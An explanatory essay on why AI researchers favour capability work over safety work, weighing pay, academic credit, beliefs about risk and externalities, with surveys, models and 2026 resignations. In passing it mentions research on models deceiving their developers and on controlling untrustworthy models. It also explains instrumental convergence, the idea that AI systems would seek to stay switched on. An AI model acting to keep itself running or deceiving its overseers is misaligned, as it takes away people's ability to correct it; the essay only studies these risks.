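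Eleven adverts are a small and haphazard sample, and base salary is only part of what these companies pay. If Epoch AI is right that most researchers at frontier developers earn about $1 million, more than half of their pay comes from shares and bonuses. A company could give capability researchers far more shares without this appearing in its adverts.

Still, a 10 percent difference in salary is much too small to explain why capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by ten to one or more. On a salary of $400,000, the difference is $40,000, or $24,000 after tax at 40 percent. Anyone willing to give up more than that to work on safety should choose the safety job. So for ordinary researchers inside these companies, the pay explanation has to depend mainly on how many jobs of each kind there are.

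If a developer wanted many more safety researchers and couldn't find them, it would have reason to pay them more than capability researchers. The adverts show no such premium, which suggests that safety research is short of posts rather than willing applicants. The inference isn't secure, because large companies often set pay by seniority across all departments and may be slow to change it for one kind of work.

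Money probably matters more in the choice between a developer and a university or nonprofit. Celia Ford's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Transformer, 2026) described several economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies. The median American professor in philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. Ford thought access might tempt them even more than pay, since outsiders can't examine the newest models or see how companies make decisions about them. Few of these people were hired to make models more capable, so pay and access can also help developers fill jobs concerned with the effects of AI, when they decide to create them.

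### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Creating a research job doesn't guarantee the chips to do the work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control future AI systems that might be smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which had about 25 members when it ended.

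By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely turned down these requests from the team. One source said the team published some research, including experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas because it lacked chips.

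Nobody at OpenAI had spelled out what the pledge meant. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly all of the rest in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. That would clearly break a promise of 20 percent a year. If the promise was 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year, 2 percent would be enough only if OpenAI's total computing power had since grown to at least two and a half times its 2023 level. Under the last reading, OpenAI could technically have kept its promise until 2027, but it disbanded the team after ten months.

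The episode is good evidence for the company-demand part of the pay account. The team had a famous leader and a public promise, yet it still lost out when OpenAI divided up its chips. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, so the reasons for the refusals come from people who disagreed with them. A company might reasonably have doubted that 25 people could use a fifth of its computing power well.

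Office politics may also have played a part. Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after that, and several thought the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for it. Another source said the trouble had been there from the start. If so, the quarrel can't fully explain it, and competition from work closer to OpenAI's products becomes a more likely explanation.

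Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes. They described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Such testing is safety work that also helps a company release products, so this shift is roughly what the pay account would predict.

The departures are harder to explain by money alone. Leike joined Anthropic to work on safety, and Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, among them the cofounder John Schulman. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never used the clause and was removing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher who quit that spring, said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. V is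 large for people like these, and a shortage of computing power may lead them to change employers without moving into capability work.

### Researchers who stay in universities

University researchers are a bigger problem for the pay account. They have passed up, or at least postponed, industry salaries, and most of them don't work on safety either. In Silva's count, safety made up 6.4 percent of the papers at ten leading conferences in 2025. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry produced 32 percent of AI papers in 2019. If universities wrote the other 68 percent of the conference papers, including all the safety papers, safety would still be only about 9 percent of their work. The real figure is probably lower, since companies also publish safety papers.

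A defender of the pay account can answer that industry influences researchers before they join a company. A doctoral student who expects to apply to Google in three years has good reason to choose a topic that Google hires for, and if 70 percent of new PhDs go into industry, most students have a similar reason. Professors depend on these students for much of their research, and some professors also depend on companies for grants or chips.

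Pay is a weaker explanation for the research choices of professors with secure jobs and no plans to leave. Such a professor would usually earn the same salary for studying how to detect deception in models as for studying how to make them more accurate.

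## The case that academic credit and research culture decide

Even a professor with a secure salary competes for recognition, because citations, conference papers and prizes bring her better students and larger grants. Her students need recognition even more, because they will soon be looking for jobs.

According to the credit account, researchers choose the problems on which they can most easily earn recognition. In machine learning, that has often meant raising the score on a well-known test, and capability work is better suited to this than most safety work. The account could be true even if every job paid the same.

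### Results that are easy to check

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, usually with known answers, that researchers use to compare methods. If the best published method labels 81 percent of a set of photographs correctly and a student's new method labels 83 percent, a reviewer can see within a minute what she has achieved. She didn't have to design the test or persuade anyone that it matters. Other researchers can start trying to beat her score the next day.

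A student who wants to know whether a model would deceive its developers has more to do. She has to build a situation in which deception would benefit the model, show that the model isn't merely confused, and argue that her result applies to other models. If she finds no deception, her result is negative. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes a general preference in science for positive results, which leaves many negative ones unpublished.

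Success on a benchmark can also affect what other researchers do next. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that values help decide which kinds of model the field takes up. They re-examine the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and is often said to have taken off because AlexNet won the 2012 image recognition contest. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) draws on their work to describe a loop in which heavy emphasis on performance leads other researchers to pursue it too.

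Some safety problems also have convenient scores. A researcher can count how often a chatbot answers dangerous requests and report that a new defence halves the number. If academic credit decides what researchers work on, these problems should attract more papers than safety problems without a score.

The count of papers at three leading conferences partly supports the view that researchers favor topics with an agreed test of success. Since 2019, there have been 298 papers on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) and 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), but only 9 on keeping control of an untrustworthy model. Control is a newer topic, which explains part of the difference. But the largest group was the 657 papers on interpretability, which has no single agreed test of success.

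### How credit divides researchers among problems

Under the priority rule, science mostly rewards whoever makes a discovery first. Someone who reaches the same result a month later gets little, however good the work was. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that this rule, though it looks wasteful, allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. For example, once one chemist has published the structure of a molecule, the world gains little when another finds it too.

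Safety research often doesn't meet that condition. When a team reports that it couldn't make a model reveal how to build a weapon, a second team that tries and also fails adds evidence, because the claim being tested is that nobody can do it. Under the priority rule, the second team gets little credit.

Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a selfish desire for credit can help science. He imagined a community of chemists who can use either of two methods to find the structure of an important molecule. If they all pick the more promising method and only the other one works, the community fails. Chemists who want a prize spread out more. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize, so each chemist's chance shrinks as more choose the same method.

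In Kitcher's simplest version, the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it is

p(n) = P × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here P is the highest chance of success the method can reach, and k measures how quickly the chance rises toward P as more people use the method. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both work. With 100 chemists, k = 0.1, and P equal to 50 percent for one method and 40 percent for the other, prize-seekers split about 56 to 44 in favor of the better method. The ideal split is 51 to 49. The chance that someone finds the structure is 89.3 percent with the prize-seekers' split and 89.4 percent with the ideal one, but only 50 percent if everyone uses the better method.

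Credit works well in this case because the first few people on a neglected method make a large difference. Some problems need a bigger group before anyone gets far, and Kitcher modelled those too. If the critical mass is m people, the chance of success with fewer than m is

p(n) = P × (3n²/m² − 2n³/m³)

and with m or more it is simply P.

Suppose 100 researchers can each work on either a famous benchmark or a way to detect deception in models. Each problem needs 20 people to reach its highest chance of success, which is 60 percent for the benchmark and 30 percent for detecting deception. Solving either problem brings the same credit, which goes to one person, and everyone working on that problem has an equal chance of getting it.

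If all 100 researchers start on the benchmark, each has a 0.6 percent chance of getting the credit. A researcher who leaves to work alone on deception has a 0.22 percent chance, so nobody leaves. But 80 of the 100 add nothing, since 20 people would have had the same 60 percent chance of success on the benchmark.

Kitcher's remedy for this crowding is for a whole laboratory to switch at once, as graduate students do when their professor takes up a new subject. If ten people moved to deception together, they would have a 15 percent chance of solving it, or 1.5 percent each, which is much better than staying. Others would then follow until about 67 people worked on the benchmark and 33 on deception, and both problems would have their full chance of success.

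This remedy fails if the benchmark brings much more credit. Suppose solving it earns three times as much credit as solving deception. A 0.6 percent chance of solving the benchmark is then worth as much as a 1.8 percent chance of solving deception. People who left together would each get at most about a 1.7 percent chance, in a group of 15, so no group would gain by moving and all 100 would stay on the benchmark.

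Credit-seeking therefore spreads researchers well when small groups can make progress or laboratories can move together, and when the credit for a result roughly matches its value to society. Credit matches value automatically for Kitcher's chemists, because both methods lead to the same molecule. Capability and safety researchers solve different problems, and the credit for each depends on what their colleagues happen to admire.

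Kitcher's model also assumes that researchers know how many people are working on each method. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested how much this assumption matters by simulating 500 researchers who chose between an easier and a harder project. Both projects had the same reward and maximum chance of success, and researchers earned credit according to how much they raised their project's chance of success. When everyone could see what everyone was doing, most chose the harder project. Muldoon and Weisberg then shortened the distance over which researchers could see each other. At half the original distance, most chose the easier project, and below about 30 percent of it, nobody chose the harder one.

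Someone who sees only a few colleagues underestimates how crowded the easy project is, and so overestimates how much one more person would add. A simulation can't show how often this happens in practice, but three machine learning conferences have accepted more than 55,000 papers since 2019, and nobody can keep track of what all those authors are doing.

### What the authors of highly cited papers emphasised

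The best-known evidence about what machine learning rewards is now several years old. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and marked every quality its authors presented as desirable.

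Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89 percent, efficiency in 84 percent and novelty in 77 percent. But 68 percent mentioned no need in society that the work might serve, and 98 percent mentioned no possible harm. Some researchers who had worked on identifying people in images and on swapping faces were among those who left out harms. Birhane and colleagues add that some reviewers regard beating every earlier system as a noteworthy or even necessary contribution.

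Researchers write papers to persuade reviewers, so these figures are good evidence of what successful authors thought reviewers wanted. They are weaker evidence that the desire for credit kept people out of safety research, because "performance" covers more than capability. For example, Birhane and colleagues put a sentence under performance that is about keeping a classifier accurate when an attacker tampers with its inputs, which many people would call safety work. The coding also required judgement, and pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they agreed better on whether it discussed harms (0.79).

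The share of the papers with an author from a company rose from 24 percent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 percent in 2018 and 2019. Some of the emphasis on performance could therefore reflect what companies wanted, as the pay account would predict.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Abstracts in computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty, much as Birhane and colleagues had found. But abstracts on operating systems and computer architecture also emphasised performance, along with efficiency. Machine learning may therefore resemble other kinds of engineering, where people mostly get credit for making something work better.

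The newer study covers only abstracts and uses different categories, so it isn't an exact replication. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic methods and found that these methods favoured values easy to spot. Neither study covers papers from after 2022, when the share of safety papers at the leading conferences began to rise quickly.

### A field with its own institutions

For years safety research had low standing in universities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A doctoral student whose professors felt that way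 had good reason to pick another topic.

Many safety researchers left the academic system and built their own, with separate training programmes, donors and places to publish. They often post results on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Krueger asked some of them why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

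Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Someone who expects AI to match humans within two years may think that is too long to wait.

In Kitcher's terms, these researchers formed a group large enough to leave together. People who would have been isolated in a computer science department could earn recognition from each other. But praise on a forum may mean little to a university hiring committee. It also does little to attract established capability researchers, who would have to give up their reputation and build a new one in another community.

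The separate system can also produce its own crowding. Krueger's and Saphra's colleagues in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the subject "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Saphra and a coauthor gave a simpler explanation for why academics joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

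Nobody has measured well how separate safety and capability researchers are. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' co-author links were with other safety specialists. But they included only papers on safety and AI ethics, so the figure measures how separate safety researchers are from ethics researchers. The same people could have written many capability papers together without changing the figure.

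Academic attitudes to safety have changed a good deal. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But some topics still meet resistance. Researchers told The Attack Surface, a newsletter, that people outside the leading companies discuss self-improving AI systems less often and with more scepticism, though universities are taking more interest.

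### Status inside the developers

Companies give their own kinds of credit, such as promotion, praise from senior staff and a part in building a famous model. In September 2026 Reuters reported on videos Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, had recorded of current and former AI company employees. Seetharaman writes in *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent*, the French version of the story, that employees said developers valued people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

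Palisade Research made the videos so that people worried about AI could speak directly to the public, and employees who were happy with their company's priorities had little reason to take part. Urging caution is also different from doing safety research. A person who asks to delay a model's launch by three months may be much less popular than an engineer who helps the company launch it by making it more reliable at refusing dangerous requests, even if both work on safety.

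Developers also control how much credit their researchers can earn outside the company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

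Capability researchers at AI developers probably face tighter limits on publishing than safety researchers there do, so the safety researchers may find it easier to build a reputation outside the company. Capability researchers are more likely to be rewarded inside the company, with status and pay.

### Why higher citations don't settle the matter

ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had received 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. If academics looked down on safety research, one might expect them to cite it less.

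Most conference papers on safety now come from outside the safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three leading conferences had a verified link to safety organisations or funders. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text (16 percent) had one. The search may have missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, but including them would barely change the result. Most researchers without such links were presumably hoping for ordinary academic credit.

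These findings count against the claim that safety research is still bad for an academic career. They fit the broader idea that researchers follow credit, since authors may have moved into safety because its standing had improved. But companies were also creating more safety jobs in these years, and ChatGPT may have changed what researchers believed about AI. Any or all of these could explain the growth in papers.

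The citation averages are also weak evidence of what a particular capability researcher would gain by switching to safety, because a few famous papers can raise an average a lot. If 5 of every 100 safety articles received 400 citations each and the other 95 received 8 or 9, the average would be 28, but a newcomer's article would probably receive 8 or 9.

The comparison group is also a problem, because many of ETO's AI articles apply standard methods in other fields. A researcher who regularly publishes at NeurIPS may already average well over 16 citations. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles, and their researchers would probably attract many citations on any subject.

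How often a researcher is cited also depends on when she joins the field. The number of safety articles grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, and in a field growing that fast, many new authors cite the few earlier papers. Someone who joins after growth slows will have fewer later authors to cite her.

Changing subject also sets researchers back, an effect that *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied among scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. For example, a capability researcher might write four papers a year that each receive 20 citations, for a total of 80. If she moves to safety and manages only one paper a year for the first two years, at 28 citations each, she loses 52 citations a year, or 104 in total. Once she is back to four papers a year, she gets 112 citations a year, 32 more than before. She would then need another three and a quarter years to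 make up the loss, which is more than five years after the move.

A doctoral student who has two years left and then needs a job can't wait that long. A new student has no earlier specialism to give up, so the higher average could attract her. This may be one reason safety can grow quickly among young researchers while their professors keep their existing specialisms.

Reviewers' scores and hiring decisions would be better evidence than citations, because they affect careers sooner. Birhane and colleagues describe acceptance at NeurIPS or ICML as a valuable commodity in evaluating researchers. But no one seems to have published a comparison of the scores that safety and capability papers receive, or of how often universities hire and promote the people who write them.

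Counts of accepted papers can't replace such a comparison. Safety papers made up 8.3 percent of the papers accepted in 2026. If they made up 10 percent of submissions, reviewers accepted them less often than other papers, and if they made up 6 percent, reviewers accepted them more often.

Tenured professors are again the hardest group to explain. They could go five years with few publications and keep their jobs, and safety research no longer seems embarrassing, yet most of them still work on something else. Some may enjoy their subject, and others may doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify leaving it.

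## The case that researchers' beliefs about risk decide

A professor who thinks AI will almost certainly stay under human control has little reason to leave a subject she knows well to study how AI might escape that control. According to the belief account, most machine learning researchers are in roughly her position and choose capability work because they expect it to do more good. On this account, they would choose it even if every job paid the same and every paper earned the same credit.

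A researcher who thinks the danger is large may still choose to work on capabilities. She may think the danger is thirty years away, so people can deal with it later, or that nobody can do useful safety research yet because the dangerous systems will work differently from today's. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of disaster and no way to lower it has no more reason to do safety work than someone who sees no danger at all. This makes the explanation hard to test, because surveys more often measure how large researchers think the risk is than whether they think research could reduce it.

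### How large researchers think the risk is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading venues. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or about 15 percent, took part. Some of them estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the wording of the question varied between groups.

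| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction in that way can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the people who were asked about loss of control gave the higher median, so the estimates are clearly rough. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which changing the question changed college graduates' estimates by a factor of nearly a million. Those who saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the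 survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the first wording. The median doubled while the mean barely rose, probably because people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more.

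Researchers appear much less worried when asked a different question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, about 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control. More named malicious use, ordinary misuse or misinformation. In the full sample of 4,260 researchers, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

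Both surveys can be accurate. A researcher may give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry most about fake videos, which she sees every week. Her main worry probably predicts her choice of research better than a number she came up with to answer a questionnaire. O'Donovan and colleagues' results therefore support the belief account more strongly than the AI Impacts medians count against it.

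Neither survey covers frontier developers well. More than three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from frontier developers because those companies now publish less. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent share was about the same in universities and industry, but industry includes far more than frontier developers.

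### Whether research could help now

Grace and colleagues also asked about the alignment problem. They described it using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. About 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. One would expect roughly these answers from people who take the danger seriously but doubt that research can do much about it yet.

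In the same survey, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. This may not count against the belief account, because a person can want more safety researchers without wanting to become one.

Some researchers may not know the arguments for worrying. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, and found that 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The least worried people knew the least about such ideas. Reading about safety may have made people worry, but people who were already worried may also have read more about it. Field recruited most of the roughly ten safety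 researchers in the sample through a single safety fellowship, so their answers may not be typical.

In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI better at science than the best human scientists, was too far away to worry about. Probably many of the same people were among the 43 percent who thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with this and also thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Some of them may have had nearer dangers in mind, such as biological weapons.

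The belief that AGI is far off has become harder to hold. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In the latest survey, that year was 2042. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 percent thought AGI already existed and 24 percent expected it within two years. The poll was small and its definition of AGI only required AI to match a well-trained person, so the results aren't directly comparable with Field's. If people stayed out of safety research because they thought AGI was far off, the number of safety researchers should now be rising quickly, as the number of safety papers has.

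### Worried researchers who work on capabilities

Many researchers who think the risk is high still don't work on it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. Suppose a tenth of all respondents did safety work, which is near the top of the range in the published counts, and that all of them were in this worried group. The other 41 percent, about four fifths of the group, would be working on something else.

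Many of the best-known people with high estimates already work on safety, so they don't illustrate the difficulty. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Jacob Coxon is a better example, having spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026 and warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

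International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Coxon as saying that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic the stakes were "well-understood". If Coxon is right, staff at the two companies held quite different beliefs about the risk, yet both companies built stronger models. That is what one would expect if beliefs had little influence on the work, though the comparison is one person's impression.

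*How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, lists reasons that people who fear AI give for building it anyway: they hope to manage the risks, they think superintelligence will arrive whatever any one person does, and they want the right people to control it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51 percent of researchers considered AGI inevitable. Those researchers were more likely than others to worry about extinction or alignment, and also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. The two views may belong to different people, but someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can consistently hold both.

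### If someone else would take the job

If someone else would do the work anyway, quitting changes little. Let q be the output a researcher would have produced and r the share of it that her employer can refill after she leaves. Her resignation then reduces the employer's output by

(1 − r) × q

If a researcher would have produced 100 units of work and the developer replaces 90 percent of it after she quits, her quitting removes 10 units. The 90 percent is only an illustration, but whether a worried researcher stays can depend on r, the share replaced.

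The worried researcher from the pay example would give up $150,000 a year after tax to do safety work. Suppose her only reason is that capability work endangers people. If she decides that 90 percent of the harm would happen without her, and cares only about the difference she makes, she would give up just $15,000. A capability job would then have to pay only $25,000 more before tax to attract her, instead of $250,000. Her belief about the danger hasn't changed, but pay now has much more influence on what she does. Some people don't reason this way; a doctor, for example, may refuse to take part in an execution even though a colleague would step in.

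The argument also makes safety jobs look less valuable. If a researcher takes a safety post that had many good applicants, she adds only the difference between her work and the next candidate's. She would add more by starting a project that nobody else would have done.

How much of the lost work a developer can recover depends first on who else is available. For an ordinary post with hundreds of strong applicants, the next person may be nearly as good. A star researcher is harder to replace, and in Epoch AI's example the next best researcher would recover only two thirds of the output. The developer also loses work to delays. If a post stays empty for three months and the new person works at half speed for another three, the loss is four and a half months of work, or 19 percent over two years, even if the replacement is eventually just as good.

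When a researcher leaves, her colleagues can replace more of her work if chips limit progress more than people do, because they can use the computing power she leaves behind. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most. They thought that halving researcher effort would have been among the least harmful changes, though it would still have slowed progress substantially. If AI systems take over much of the research, a developer could replace nearly everything one person did.

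The result also changes when the whole field is counted instead of one company. Suppose the developer replaces her with a rival's researcher, who produces 90 units. The rival then fills that post with a new PhD who would otherwise have gone to a bank and who produces 90 percent as much, or 81 units. Together, the two posts used to produce 190 units and now produce 171, so the field loses 19 units, while the developer alone loses 10. If the new PhD would otherwise have done safety work, safety research also loses a person.

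Researchers are also harder to replace when many leave together. A developer that easily replaces one pretraining researcher might struggle to replace fifty in the same month. Each of the fifty could be right that leaving alone would achieve little, even though leaving as a group would achieve a lot.

### Careful developers and influence from inside

Other worried researchers think their work does good because it helps a careful company stay ahead of careless ones. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 percent if a careful developer builds the first superhuman system and 15 percent if a careless one does. A researcher who raises the careful developer's chance of being first by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points. But her discoveries might also speed up everyone else and leave less time for safety research. If that raised the risk by 0.2 percentage points, her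 work would do more harm than good.

This argument is hard to combine with the one about replacement. If someone else would do 90 percent of her work, she adds only a tenth as much to the careful company's lead as she would if no one could replace her. She has to discount the benefit of her work by as much as she discounts the harm.

The argument also depends on picking the right company. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports Daniel Kokotajlo's view that senior people at the developers see themselves as the good side and believe stopping would make things worse. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, responded to such reasoning by saying that the companies could stop on their own if they wanted to. Coxon had worked at two of the companies and considered neither responsible.

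People who hope to influence a developer from inside could often do so in a safety job, so this hope supports capability work only if the people who build the main models have more say in how the company uses them. They may well have more say, since some employees describe them as having higher status. The argument for capability work is also stronger if a worried researcher would be replaced by someone less worried, even one who did equally good technical work. However, Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, described a company that was becoming more closed and harder to steer, according to Yeni Akit. Leaving can also bring influence, as Coxon's resignation did when newspapers around the world reported the warning.

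These reasons are convenient for people in well-paid jobs, some of whom may have adopted them after taking the job. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely to think the public worried too much about AI. This could be because working for a company makes people less worried, or because less worried people join companies.

### The resignations and letters of 2026

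Some people have given up jobs because of their beliefs about risk, which is hard to explain by pay or academic credit. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Alex Turner left in June and later agreed publicly with Coxon.

But not everyone who resigned feared extinction. Scripps News reported in February that Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI over its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because the company lacked the careful habits found at nuclear plants and airports. The newsletter thezvi describes Robinson as not very worried about existential risk.

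Several of those who left had worked on safety, so their resignations didn't move anyone out of capability research. Turner's job was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, had led its research on safeguards. Unless such people continue their work elsewhere, their departures worsen the shortage of safety researchers.

Far more people stayed in their jobs and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026 that asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development. It had more than 1,250 signatories by the time of Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, including Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. The letter, which the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark reprinted, warns that AI capabilities could outrun human control and that each company faces intense pressure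 not to slow down alone. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and a person could sign without believing that extinction is likely. Still, the letter shows that many people keep building these systems even though they take the danger seriously.

None of this shows how many researchers choose their work because of what they believe about risk. Journalists hear about people who resign publicly. If 10 percent of the roughly 11,000 employees at the four developers that Glass.ai studied left in a year, there would be 1,100 departures, and a handful of public statements would reveal little about the rest. Some might have left out of fear, and others for a better offer. Resignations also miss the people most worried about the danger if they never applied for a capability job.

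## The case that developers do not bear the cost of the risk

The externality explanation is that a developer does too much capability work because most of the loss from a disaster would fall on outsiders. This can happen even if its managers know exactly how large the risk is. But outsiders also receive most of the benefit of capability work, which would tend to make the developer do too little. A small model can help determine which effect is larger.

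### What the developer gains and what society gains

The model is an illustration, and nobody has measured most of its inputs. Suppose a developer moves one researcher from safety work to capability work. The move brings society a benefit of B dollars, but it also raises the probability of a disaster by ΔR. If the disaster would cost society L dollars, the expected loss from the move is L × ΔR, and society's net gain is

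B − LΔR

The developer receives only a fraction κ of the benefit as profit (its capture share) and bears only a fraction θ of the loss (its borne share). Its own net gain is

κB − θLΔR

For example, a move might have a benefit of $10 million and an expected loss of $30 million, a net expected loss to society of $20 million. But if the developer captures a tenth of the benefit and bears a hundredth of the loss, it gains $1 million and expects to lose only $300,000, so it goes ahead.

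The first researchers to move probably add little risk, because the remaining safety staff can take over their most urgent tasks. Later moves add more. The developer continues until its own gain falls to zero, which happens when

LΔR = (κ/θ) × B

At that point, society's gain from the last move is

B × (1 − κ/θ)

This is negative when κ is greater than θ, and then too many people do capability work. If κ is smaller, too few do. If the two are equal, the developer stops where society would want it to, even if both are only 2 percent, because it ignores the same proportion of the benefit and of the loss.

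A government could correct the excess with a charge of the kind Pigou proposed for polluters. Society does best if the moves stop when LΔR equals B. At that point the developer would still gain κB − θB from another move, so a charge per researcher of

(κ − θ) × B

would remove its reason to continue.

### A disaster that kills every American

To put numbers into the model, one has to put a price on a life. American government agencies use about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, as Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Figures like this reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. If a typical person would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, a million such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. On this basis, a disaster that killed all 340 million Americans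 would cost

$10 million × 340 million = $3.4 quadrillion

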